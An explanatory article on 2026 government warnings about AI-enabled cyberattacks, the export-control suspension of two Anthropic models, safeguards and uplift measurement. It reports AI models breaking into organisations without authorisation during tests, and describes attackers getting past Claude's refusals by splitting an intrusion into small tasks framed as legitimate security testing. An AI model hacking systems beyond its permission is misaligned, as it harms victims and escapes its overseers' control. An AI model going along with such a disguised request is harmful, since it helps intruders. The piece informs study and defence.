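# Government warnings about AI-enabled cyberattacks and the temporary suspension of AI models

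## Frontier models, their safeguards and the ways access can be stopped

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, which include the strongest systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. During 2026, several of these models became so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that governments began to treat access to them as a security matter. In June, the US government applied export controls to two models from the American company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. A group of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after about two weeks, while Fable 5 stayed off for everyone for almost three weeks. Developers have also held models back voluntarily, both before and after that order. A suspension is a temporary stop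 to a model's release, use or training, whether a government orders it or the developer chooses it.

### Hosted models and published weights

Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns a request into an answer. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on servers that they own or rent. Customers send text to those servers and get text back, without ever having the weights. The company can therefore withdraw a model by no longer accepting requests, which is how Anthropic could cut off every user in the world without changing anything on their computers.

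Some developers publish their models' weights instead. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way on 16 June 2026, four days after the US order against Anthropic's models, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology page about the government's testing centre. An order to the developer does not apply to people who run downloaded copies, and those copies would still work even if Z.ai deleted the weights from its site. Anyone running a copy also decides whether to put any filter on it, and can retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything.

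Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them, which is one reason developers guard them closely. Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Hosted models are not fully secure either. A few outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, on the day Anthropic announced it in April. But a company can cut off an intruder's access to a hosted model, which it cannot do once the weights have been copied.

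### One skill, two uses

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its developers never intended. Suppose a program for opening pictures sets aside room for a caption of 1,000 characters but never checks the caption's length. A longer caption spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who writes the extra text carefully may get the computer to run their own instructions. A maintainer who finds the mistake adds the missing check and ships an update, while an intruder writes an exploit, which is code that uses the mistake to gain access. Both do the same work to find the mistake, and they could ask a model for help in the same words. Maintainers also have a legitimate use for exploit code, because they often want proof that a reported flaw is real before they spend a week on it.

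Defensive and offensive security work differ in permission and intention, and a typed request rarely proves either. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) therefore treats a request to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous and a request to build a chain of exploits as clearly harmful. Finding vulnerabilities can be defensive. For example, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced in April that it had found and patched 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. It had access to the model through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that look after critical software.

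Defenders have the longer job, though, because they must confirm a flaw, repair it, distribute the repair and get people to install it, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. By September, maintainers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws that Mythos users had discovered, according to a count by the security researcher Patrick Garrity.

Cyber uplift is therefore a more useful measure of a model's danger than raw skill. It is the extra ability to carry out a cyberattack that a person gains from the model, compared with the tools already available. If older models find the same flaw just as well, the new model adds little uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

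### The layers of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, the measures that keep a model from helping with harmful tasks. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Separate safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and answers and block those they classify as potentially harmful. On Fable 5, a blocked request goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice.

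Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes let harmful ones through, so the developer has to choose which mistake it prefers. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this buffer a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A request near the line has to look very clearly safe to get through, so the model refuses some ordinary debugging work. The buffer also hinders attackers, because a trick that gets only slightly past the classifier reaches only the harmless requests in the buffer, which are of no value to the attacker.

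Monitoring detects misuse after the event. One question about a hospital's network may mean nothing, but an analyst can recognise a pattern in forty questions from the same account, each about a different part of that network, and the company can then close the account. This requires the developer to retain conversations. Deleting them at once, as some business customers want for confidentiality, removes much of this protection, but keeping them for months creates a store of sensitive material worth stealing.

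A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. The user words or arranges a request so unusually that the model or its classifiers fail to recognise it as one they should block. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so the existence of one is not very informative by itself. A narrow jailbreak unblocks a single behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. This difference mattered a great deal in the June dispute.

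### Misuse and unauthorised action

News reports about "AI hacking" cover two dangers. In the first, a person uses a model to attack someone. In the second, a model breaks into a system without authorisation, usually while working on a task set by the model's developer.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main cases of the second kind from the summer of 2026. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta and Google later reported break-ins by their own models during cybersecurity tests. In Meta's case, a mistake in setting up the test had left the model with internet access.

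Misuse by customers and unauthorised action by the model itself depend on the same skill but call for different remedies. Refusals, classifiers and account monitoring mostly restrain customers. To guard against unauthorised action, a developer needs sealed test environments, supervision of what the model does inside them, and training that keeps the model within set limits. Taking a model off the market likewise stops customers from using it but lets the developer's own experiments continue.

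Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, distinguishes the risk of misuse from the risk of losing control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) ties the first to the safeguards that developers build and test, and the second to careful training, the ability to inspect a model, and a willingness to hold it back. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), also lists loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks separately.

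Reporting often fails to separate misuse by people from unauthorised action by models, sometimes because nobody knows which has happened. KTVU lists an attempt to hack a Canadian government website among cases of models that circumvented human instructions, although the research group Transluce, which described the attempt, did not confidently attribute it to OpenAI's agents. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) includes the Canadian government among the recent targets of "AI-assisted cyberattacks", a phrase that suggests a human attacker using AI as a tool. It is unclear whether the two reports refer to the same event. Private warnings to officials, the June order and the argument over jailbreaks chiefly concern misuse, but unauthorised action is also relevant because it has since become a reason for developers to stop their own models.

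### Four kinds of suspension

A developer can keep a finished model inside the company, release it only to selected organisations (usually defenders), or withdraw it after customers have started using it. It can also pause training or internal use of a model that the public may not know exists. A government could in principle order any of these steps, but known orders cover only some of them.

| Kind of suspension | Ordered by a government | Chosen by the developer |
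|---|---|---|
| Release withheld | No publicly known case | OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 (KTVU) |
| Release restricted | Mythos 5 returns on 26 June 2026 only to a set of US organisations, with government approval (Anthropic) | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview only to Glasswing partners from April 2026 |
| Withdrawal after release | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline after the order of 12 June 2026 (Anthropic) | No publicly known case over cyber risk |
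| Pause of training or internal use | No publicly known case | Anthropic moves the start of its next model's training from November 2026 to January 2027 (Mathur) |

The June withdrawal fits its cell imperfectly because the government ordered only a restriction. The order barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the two models but left Americans free to use them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models worldwide.

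One announcement can also combine several measures. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improved, limited the internal use of one model, and postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for the next one. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the six-week delay applies to the release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* separates the measures and reports that the six weeks apply to pretraining, as do Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and Mathur. The evidence better supports applying the six weeks to pretraining.

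### The government bodies involved

The US Commerce Department matters most because it has both an enforcement arm and a testing arm. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls and grants or refuses licences. An export control directive forbids giving a controlled item to certain foreign recipients without a licence. The law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export", which helps explain how an export order could affect a foreign engineer in California.

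The testing arm is still better known as CAISI, short for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its name for most of 2026. NIST's page now gives its official name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name matches Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* describes.

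CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of what their models can do in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. The centre is small for this task. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and notes that it had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research.

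It has also become less clear who directs the agency. In October the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office advises the president on cyber policy and coordinates it across agencies.

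The two remaining American agencies are operational. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian federal networks and advises operators of power, water and other essential services.

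Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023, tests frontier models and often gets access before launch, according to The Jakarta Post. It is a government research body and has no power to block a release. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence. After the institute's latest tests, the NCSC issued its own warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC's deputy technical chief stressed that the tests did not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports.

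Britain and the United States also belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In June, the alliance's cyber agencies publicly warned that assumptions about risk could go out of date within months (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026).

### Timeline, March to December 2026

- March: Anthropic reportedly warns US officials in private about Claude Mythos, a model it has not yet released.
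- 7 April: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts it to Project Glasswing partners.
- 2 June: An executive order sets out the US government's approach to the security of advanced AI.
- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners.
- 12 June: The US government applies export controls to both models, and Anthropic switches them off for all users.
- 22 June: The Five Eyes cyber agencies issue their joint warning.
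- 26 June: The US government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- 30 June: The US government lifts the controls.
- 1 July: Anthropic restores Fable 5 to users worldwide.
- 21 July: OpenAI attributes the break-in at Hugging Face to its own AI.
- 30 July: Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organisations.
- 18 September: Google reports that Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU.
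- 28 September: OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra.
- 29 September: Trump signs Executive Order 14434, and technology executives sign a voluntary White House accord on AI.
- 30 November: Amodei announces Anthropic's delays to release and training.
- 1 December: UK AISI reports that two OpenAI models have solved its hardest simulated network attack.

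## How a model is judged capable of helping cyberattackers

Cyber uplift is a difference between two probabilities. Take an attacker, a target and a limited amount of time. The attacker has some chance of breaking in with the tools already available, and some higher chance with those tools plus the new model:

Uplift = chance of success with the new model and all other tools − chance of success with the other tools alone

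Both chances depend on the attacker's skill, and the second also depends on what rival developers have released. The same model can therefore give one person a lot of uplift and another very little.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice and an expert each spend 20 hours trying to break into a company's network. With existing tools, the novice succeeds 2% of the time and the expert 70%. A new model raises these figures to 30% and 80%, so its uplift is 28 percentage points for the novice and 10 for the expert. Now suppose a rival publishes the weights of another model, which raises the novice's success rate to 25% without the first model. The first model's uplift for the novice drops to 5 points, although it is as capable as before and a novice without it is now more likely to succeed.

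The comparison also depends on speed. If the model also cuts the expert's time per attempt from 20 hours to 5, the expert can attack 20 companies in 100 hours instead of 5, and breaks into 16 on average instead of 3.5. The novice, who still needs 20 hours per attempt, goes from 0.1 break-ins to 1.5. So although the model raises the novice's success rate more, it adds far more break-ins when the expert uses it.

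The direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial in which people of similar skill work with or without the model. Such trials are slow and need many participants. Most published evidence on frontier models comes from tests in which the model works alone, and readers have to infer from its skill how much it would help a person. UK AISI's latest tests, for example, did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

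### Hacking puzzles and exploit tests

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag task, a puzzle borrowed from hacking competitions. The tester hides a string of text, the "flag", behind a weakness in a program or website, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve it. Scoring is easy because the model either produces the flag or doesn't.

The 73% figure that the press quoted for Claude Mythos Preview comes from puzzles like these. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed expert-level capture-the-flag tasks 73% of the time, averaged over five runs. Each run could use up to 50 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025, so the result was an advance, but 73% is not the chance that Mythos Preview would break into a company. On easier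 "apprentice" tasks, the model scored above 85%, which UC Today describes as broadly comparable to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

A puzzle tests a single skill. It usually contains a weakness planted for the solver to find, and nobody is watching for intruders. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, lists puzzles' lack of realism, limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring as reasons the institute began building its own simulated networks.

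Puzzles are still useful for tracking progress over time. UK AISI estimates how long each puzzle would take a human expert, then works out the longest tasks that a model completes with 80% reliability. This length is the model's time horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

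The institute can't say by how much, because its tasks have become too easy. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. When the institute removes the limit, the success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. It also timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The evidence for rapid improvement is good, but any precise time horizon for the newest models is a guess.

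Exploit tests are closer to what an attacker needs. The tester gives the model a vulnerability and asks for a working exploit. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one such test, ExploitBench. Because the model's training data might have contained the answers, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra managed to run its own code far more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and used much less text. During the test, it also discovered two zero-days, flaws unknown to the people who could repair them, and used them in a chain of exploits.

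An exploit is only part of an attack, though. The attacker also has to deliver it to the victim, move through the network afterwards and avoid detection. A model can evidently get much better at exploiting vulnerabilities without getting much better at avoiding detection. When the security company Irregular tested some of these skills separately for *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities but scored 52% on evasion, against 51% for its predecessor.

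### UK AISI's simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model can carry out a whole attack. UK AISI's first well-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and divides the attack into 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the entire network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. It tells the model to attack, gives it access to the network and lets it use up to 100 million tokens. It then scores the model by the number of attempts that reach the end and the average number of steps completed.

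In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that it completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office computing that came before the control system, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed both ranges.

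| Model | Simulated network | Attempts that reached the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
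| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts each, two equally good models could easily score 3 and 6 by chance. The newer Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, is stronger evidence that it had improved. GPT-5.5's score also changed between reports, from 2 of 10 in the institute's first account, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, to 3 of 10 in the later one.

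The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 both nearly completed the full 32 steps when the institute tested them. In the same tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which is about seven months older. On the puzzles it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which put it about four months behind. According to AISI, the gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. These gaps matter for uplift because they indicate how long a closed model keeps its advantage over tools that no developer can withdraw.

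The early ranges had no defenders or security software, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had gained access. To learn more, it spent five months building Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional research company. Its defences included automated protection on its computers, encrypted or signed internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators, according to Help Net Security. The institute did not plant a route through the network. Each model started on one machine without login credentials, and its only objective was to recover the hashed (scrambled) password of the research network's chief administrator.

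UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass its hardest cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. UK AISI saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, which it had not seen on any earlier range.

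A setup error let the models pass off their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking through the outer machines. The institute said they began from "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). It had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections for stored passwords, and no security team was there to respond. The experiment therefore provides only weak evidence about whether the models can break into a network from outside, and none about whether they can outwit a competent defender.

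Other features made the test harder than many real attacks. Zero Energy had none of the forgotten old equipment or careless users that intruders rely on, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC thinks it may be more secure than many live company networks. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technical chief, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He bases this on experience of how badly organisations protect themselves, and the simulation gives it some support because the models needed no help with the part they were tested on.

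### OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds

A developer still has to decide which results should change how it handles a model. OpenAI sets capability levels in its Preparedness Framework, which requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It can do this by automating complete operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

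"Critical" also has two alternative conditions. The model must be able either to find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them with no human help, or to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, and limited access to the strongest cyber functions. Besides the V8 results, it cited expert-led tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. When the browser opened a file that Astra had prepared, the model's exploits escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

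Whether a browser and an operating system amount to "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement. Irregular found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's conclusion. The two findings may be compatible, because "hardened" can describe anything from a well-maintained browser to a constantly guarded network, and the companies did not necessarily test the same things. Three months later, Zero Energy gave OpenAI's classification some support under the second condition, because the models received only an objective and had to work out their own route through a protected network. But the objective was narrow, and the setup error weakens the evidence here too.

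Neither High nor Critical measures uplift. High comes closer because its definition refers to bottlenecks, which hold attackers back today. Critical describes what a model can do alone, so a model would still meet it even if rival models could do the same. This makes sense for a developer that also worries about a model acting without authorisation, where no human attacker is involved, but it is less useful for deciding whether withdrawing one model would make anyone safer.

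Anthropic, by contrast, judged each model's cyber skills case by case through 2025, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework, had formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research but none for cyberattacks. In 2026 it drew a line for Fable 5 between finding vulnerabilities and building chains of exploits, but that line determines which requests the safeguards should block, not when a model is too capable to release. The lack of a formal cyber threshold leaves Anthropic freer to respond to a surprising result but gives outsiders less to check its decision against.

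### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview as too dangerous for general release, sceptics suspected the company of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If so, Mythos Preview offered little extra help to anyone who already had GPT-5.5, but both models could still be dangerous. UK AISI's results fit that possibility, since both models were well above the earlier trend.

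Anthropic's exploit results on the Firefox browser may also overstate the breadth of the model's skill, because most of its successes relied on the same two bugs. A success rate that depends on two unusually convenient flaws mainly shows that the model can recognise those flaws and exploit them repeatedly. That ability is still useful to an attacker, who needs only one good flaw, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would do against a program without flaws that are so easy to exploit.

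The security company AISLE showed small open models, which run on cheap hardware, the code containing one of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised, and they found it too. This is good evidence that small models can recognise a flaw in code they are shown, but much weaker evidence that they could have found it unaided, because AISLE had already picked out the relevant code. A real program may have millions of lines, and most of the work is choosing where to look and then discarding hundreds of false alarms. The uplift from Mythos Preview may therefore be larger than AISLE's result suggests.

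The best evidence against this objection is the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla patched. Mozilla's engineers had to confirm and repair the flaws in their own product, so the total does not depend on Anthropic's word, and nobody had pointed the model at 271 suspicious passages beforehand. But the total only concerns finding flaws, so it does not resolve the doubt about the two bugs, and many of the 271 may be of little use to an attacker. Measuring uplift would also require knowing how many an older model would have found with the same effort.

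Senator Mark Warner has given a second-hand account of a test on classified US systems. If accurate, it would be more alarming than any of these results. Nobody can compare such a test with The Last Ones, where the model also began with access, without knowing the starting access, the state of the defences and the number of attempts. UK AISI has published its results and methods under its own name, which makes them a much safer basis for judging the model.

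### AI in real attacks

Real attacks show what people do with these systems, although investigators rarely see a whole operation. In the best-known early case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in an espionage campaign against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only a "small number" of the attacks succeeded, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks*.

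The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use Anthropic's AI to Launch Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) describes how the attackers built a system that divided an intrusion into small technical tasks and gave each to a copy of Claude. They told the model that it was doing legitimate security testing, and no single task revealed the overall purpose. Human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to exploitation and the choice of which data to take. Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

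That percentage measures a share of the labour, not how many of the break-ins the group could have managed without Claude. The group was well resourced and relied heavily on publicly available tools, so Claude probably helped mostly by speeding up the work and reducing the staff needed. CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic* reports that the independent analyst Michal Wozniak dismissed the episode as advanced automation. He may be right about the technology, but automation can still let a small team attack 30 organisations at once. Nearly everything known about the case comes from Anthropic. Independent agencies had not confirmed the company's attribution of the attacks to the Chinese government when Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025) appeared, and China's embassy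 called the claim "unfounded speculation".

The attacks of autumn 2026 have more varied sources. Many of them involve ARTEX, an open-source program for testing networks that a Chinese engineer published in July. ARTEX contains no model, so an operator connects it to one and sets a goal, and its agents plan and carry out the steps. Microsoft found that it uses only existing attack techniques, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). But it is fast. In one campaign, the attackers went from choosing targets to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

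The identification of tools is much weaker for the attacks on governments:

| Victim | What officials confirmed | AI tool identified |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, October | An "AI generated cyber campaign" using a publicly available tool | Officials named none; Politico reported ARTEX |
| Canada, November | A breach of the export permit system, with AI-enabled tools suspected | None |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions, November | A cyberattack, apparently enabled by AI tools | None |

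The Commission detected the attack on 22 October and took several applications offline. Its spokesman would not name the tool. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) cites a Politico report that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, had detected ARTEX. CERT-EU had warned about ARTEX in early November and said that similar activity against the bodies it protects very probably involved the program. The warning makes Politico's report credible, but it doesn't identify the model connected to ARTEX.

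In Canada the breach affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents, according to BetaKit. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* reports that officials suspect the attackers used AI-enabled tools, but it doesn't name any tools. The British evidence is even weaker. Prime Minister Andy Burnham inferred the use of AI from the "speed and nature of the activity", according to Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI*. Ordinary scripts can also work quickly, so his inference is only a reasonable suspicion at an early stage of the investigation.

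None of the three governments has publicly identified a closed frontier model. Investigators could see more in South Korea because an attacker who had stolen data from banks left some of his servers open. The security company CrowdStrike found ARTEX running mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, a cheap Chinese model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). The attacker also ran Claude Code with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and with Grok 4.6, a commercial model from the American company xAI. He asked Claude for help finding places to sell the stolen data. Since Claude Code can run on other companies' models, finding it on an attacker's server does not prove that a Claude model did the hacking.

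The FBI saw a similar pattern on other attackers' servers. Chinese models were the most common, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated because they were capable enough, cheap and did not visibly resist requests presented as security testing. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) also quotes the bureau's view that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets, which would be uplift for novices. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports a more restrained assessment from the NCSC, that the frameworks exploit familiar weaknesses and give attackers nothing that ordinary criminals lacked, but make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The two agencies may be judging ARTEX against attackers of different skill, since it gives beginners new abilities but mainly saves competent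 criminals time.

The agents remain unreliable. Researchers at the security company Check Point found that they ran large attacks for a few hundred dollars but also failed and reported successes that never happened, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). An attacker can tolerate many failures because each attempt costs so little.

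Criminals may still have uses for closed frontier models. Investigators learn most from attackers who leave their servers exposed, so a more careful group could be using a better model without being detected. Amazon also caught ARTEX agents stealing the access keys of paying AI customers and using the stolen accounts to run the search for more keys. Someone with such a key can send requests to a hosted model in the customer's name and at the customer's expense until the customer or the developer notices.

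## Private warnings to officials and public warnings from governments

US officials heard about Claude Mythos from its developer, Anthropic, before UK AISI had published any test of the model and about half a year before AI-assisted attacks on Western governments became frequent. The warning reached bank chiefs in April, company boards in June and the general public by the autumn, and it became less specific as it spread. Officials learned what one model could do, while company boards heard only that AI would change their risks within months.

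### What Anthropic told officials

The public learned about Mythos by accident. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. One was a draft announcement that described Mythos as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities and predicted a wave of models that would exploit vulnerabilities much faster than defenders could respond. The draft also said Anthropic planned to give defenders access first. Anthropic blamed the leak on a mistake in configuring its publishing software.

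Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic was privately warning top officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Axios did not name the officials or give the date of the first briefing. Nolan's *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (2026) dates the warnings to at least a month before 10 April, so some officials probably knew about the model two weeks before the leak.

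Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026) reports that an Anthropic official later confirmed the briefings, saying the company had briefed senior people across the government, including at CISA and CAISI, on how Mythos Preview could help both attackers and defenders. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026), the briefings covered the model's full capabilities and came before any external release. Some customers were already trying the model by 26 March, so either the briefings came before those trials or Anthropic does not count the trials as a release.

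Officials could do more with the information if they also had access to the model. An agency that has only been briefed knows that its software probably contains undiscovered flaws, while one with access can run the model on its own systems and get a list of flaws to repair. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Anthropic had offered to help the government evaluate Mythos, but that it was unclear in early April whether the government would accept. Later that month, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* said that the NSA was using the model and that CAISI was reportedly testing it.

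CISA had heard the briefing but did not have access to the model, although more than 40 companies and organisations did. This was odd, because operators of power plants, banks and other essential services look to CISA to tell them which threats to deal with first. Axios based its report on two unnamed sources, and neither CISA nor Anthropic would comment. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and President Trump had proposed cutting up to $707 million from its budget, so it might have struggled to use the model anyway. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials negotiating wider access for civilian agencies.

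Anthropic was also warning a government that had tried to stop using its products. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department responded by declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the White House ordered federal agencies to phase out its tools, and Anthropic went to court. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, still used Mythos.

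### From the Treasury to the banks

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large US banks to a meeting at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of the executives were already in Washington for another meeting.

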